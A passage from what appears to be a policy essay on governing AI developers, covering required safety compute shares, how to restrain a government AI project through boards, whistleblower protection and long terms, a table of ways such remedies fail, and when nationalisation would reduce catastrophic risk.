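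**Required computing shares.** The law could also require each developer to use a fixed share of its computing power for safety research. This would bring in far more resources than most grants, and it wouldn't need a new agency to hand out money. But the company would choose the projects, and it could relabel work it was already doing. Suppose the required share is 10% and the company uses 4% for safety research. It could meet the requirement without changing anything it does by relabeling capability research that uses another 6%, perhaps training that makes the model better at following instructions.

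Auditors could catch the crudest cases, but much of the research serves both purposes. A better rule might require the company to give some of the computing power to outside researchers chosen by an independent panel, and to let them publish what they found. The company would then have less to gain from relabelling. Larger safety shares can also encourage laboratories to race faster, as they did in Gan's model, unless a common rule limits their speed.

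### Restraining a state developer

Lawsuits and fines are much weaker against a government. Under the principle of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue a state without its consent. The United States gives partial consent through the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows claims for ordinary negligence but excludes officials' policy judgments, harm abroad and punitive damages. The Supreme Court decided in 1972 that the Act doesn't allow strict liability either. Neither the Future of Life Institute's rule nor Weil's penalties would therefore apply to a federal AI project unless Congress changed the law.

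Changing it might not help much. A $10 billion judgment against the project would cost the average American about $29, and the official who skipped the test might pay nothing. If another agency imposed the sum as a fine, the money would only move from one public account to another. Weil thinks officials generally respond more to political incentives than to economic ones. A remedy for a state developer therefore has to change what officials know, what they are allowed to do and what happens to their careers.

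*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), has the most detailed plan. She interviewed experts about how to make a single US government project safer, without taking a position on whether to create one. Her seven features include plans for diplomatic crises, technology for verifying international agreements, and limits on how much of the research AI systems may do. The rest are mostly about getting bad news to people who can act on it.

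Technical teams would report to the project's leaders every quarter, whenever the computing power behind a model (adjusted for better methods) grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI's own policy called for new tests after every doubling, Anthropic's after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold one. If a project's next model used five times as much computing power, it would have needed two rounds of tests under OpenAI's policy, one under Anthropic's and none under Google DeepMind's. She wants reporting to start well before a model reaches the point where work must stop, so that leaders have time to respond.

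Urgent warnings would travel through a separate channel, which she bases on the CRITIC system for American intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A fast channel would have helped on the evening before the Challenger launch only if someone had chosen to use it, because the managers who heard the engineers' objections could already have telephoned their superiors.

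**Dissent and whistleblowing.** For that reason, Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes a channel through which any engineer could object. Someone else could present the case to keep the engineer anonymous, and the project would have to resolve the objection instead of just filing it. She also suggests broader legal protection. One current law protects people who reveal a "substantial and specific danger", but an engineer who has seen a model behave strangely in two tests may have only a suspicion. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

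A board of technical experts would have to approve the training of new models and any expansion of what existing models are allowed to do. Congress would make the board's decisions binding. Before each new stage, the project's staff would have to make a positive case that it was safe, and both leaders and technical staff could call an emergency halt. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe, so that the people responsible for reducing that risk would not be evaluating their own work.

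The strength of a board like this depends on how secure its members' jobs are. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies. That September a judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors. A single order also removed most of the staff of the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, even though Congress had created the office.

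Congress could set a minimum staff size by law, provide the money several years ahead and allow dismissal only for misconduct. It could also tie the board's budget to the project's, so that inspection grew with the project. None of this would help much if Congress itself wanted to get rid of the inspectors, and a president might challenge the limits on dismissal in court.

**Long terms.** Tenure matters for the people who run the project as well as for those who inspect it. The official in the earlier example had no career reason to order six more months of testing because her post lasted only three years. With the same numbers, she would order it if she expected to stay more than seven and a half years. The eight-year term of the director of the US Navy's reactor programme would be just long enough. Long terms also protect bad directors, so they work best alongside a board that can overrule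 the director.

Secrecy is the main obstacle to outside review, because a military project will classify much of what a reviewer would need to see. Reviewers with security clearances could report to a congressional committee, and the project could publish safety methods that don't reveal how to build stronger models. The project shouldn't decide alone what is too secret to share, since it could then hide its own mistakes.

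Nobody has tried this combination on an AI project. The Navy's reactor record suggests that a state body can operate under strong internal checks, but the Navy's engineers knew what made a reactor safe. A board judging whether a model is safe to train will often have to decide without good evidence. If its members fear blame, they may refuse everything, and the government will then be tempted to bypass them.

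Each of these remedies can appear to work when it doesn't, so it helps to decide in advance what failure would look like.

| Failure | Remedy | How the remedy fails | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies don't pay for the largest harms | Penalties for near misses | Companies suppress the near misses and leave the danger | Fewer reported incidents, but no better results in outside tests |
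| Same | Compulsory insurance | Insurers check paperwork | Careful and careless developers pay similar premiums |
| Same | Rules before release | Developers train models to pass the official tests | Models pass those tests and fail new ones |
| Nobody pays for shared research | Grants and prizes | Public money replaces private money | Companies cut their own safety budgets |
| Same | Required computing shares | Companies relabel capability work | The safety share rises, but outsiders see few new findings |
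| Officials gain from speed and not from safety | Inspectors who can stop work | Leaders dismiss, starve or bypass them | Empty posts, waivers, or years without a single refusal |

Some of these signs have innocent explanations. There may be fewer incidents because models have improved, and an inspector may approve everything because the project is careful. Surprise tests by people who don't depend on the developer would help to show whether these explanations are right.

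### When nationalisation would help

A government could take over AI development without buying any companies. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act might let the president control who gets computing power and compel companies to accept government contracts, though lawyers disagree about how much the law allows.

The strongest argument for nationalisation is that a single project would stop domestic laboratories from racing each other and free riding on each other's research. A levy and a common limit on speed could achieve much of this while leaving the laboratories private. Nationalisation has a clear advantage only if regulators cannot enforce such rules from outside, for example because companies hide what their computers are doing.

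Public ownership does less to correct for uncharged harm than it seems to. The company in the example stood to lose $800 billion of a $5 trillion disaster, so it counted 16% of the harm. A government that cares only about its own citizens might count 25%, but its officials also think about deadlines and promotions. If they give harm to citizens only half its proper weight, the government in effect counts 12.5%, less than the company. It counts more than the company only if officials give that harm more than 64% of its proper weight.

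For human extinction, the state has a much stronger incentive to act than the company. Halving a 1 in 1,000 risk is worth $1.7 trillion to Americans at $10 million a life, but only $400 million to the company's owners as investors. Officials would need to value each citizen's life at only about 0.12% of that $10 million to justify the $2 billion measure. But they would also have to believe that the risk is real and that holding back would lower it. A government that expects a foreign rival to build the same system anyway may doubt both that it can risk waiting and that waiting would save anyone.

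Nationalisation also creates problems of its own by putting the developer largely beyond the reach of lawsuits and making the regulator and the developer parts of the same government. It also has the drawbacks of any merger: no independent supplier could refuse an unsafe order, foreign rivals might speed up, and a few officials would hold enormous power, which is Forethought's main objection.

For nationalisation to make a catastrophe less likely, most of the following would have to be true:

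- Competition between domestic companies causes much of the danger, and ordinary rules can't restrain it.
- Foreign rivals don't speed up enough to cancel the benefit.
- Somebody outside the project can stop it, and the president can't easily remove them.
- The people in charge stay long enough to answer for their decisions, and gain nothing from hiding bad results.
- The project shares its safety methods with developers elsewhere.

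A government could test the third condition before taking over any laboratories. Congress could set up the independent board now and give it power over the private laboratories' most dangerous training runs. If the board stopped a run that the president wanted and its members kept their jobs, Congress would have some reason to trust the board with a public project. If the president dismissed them, Congress would learn of the problem while the laboratories were still separate.
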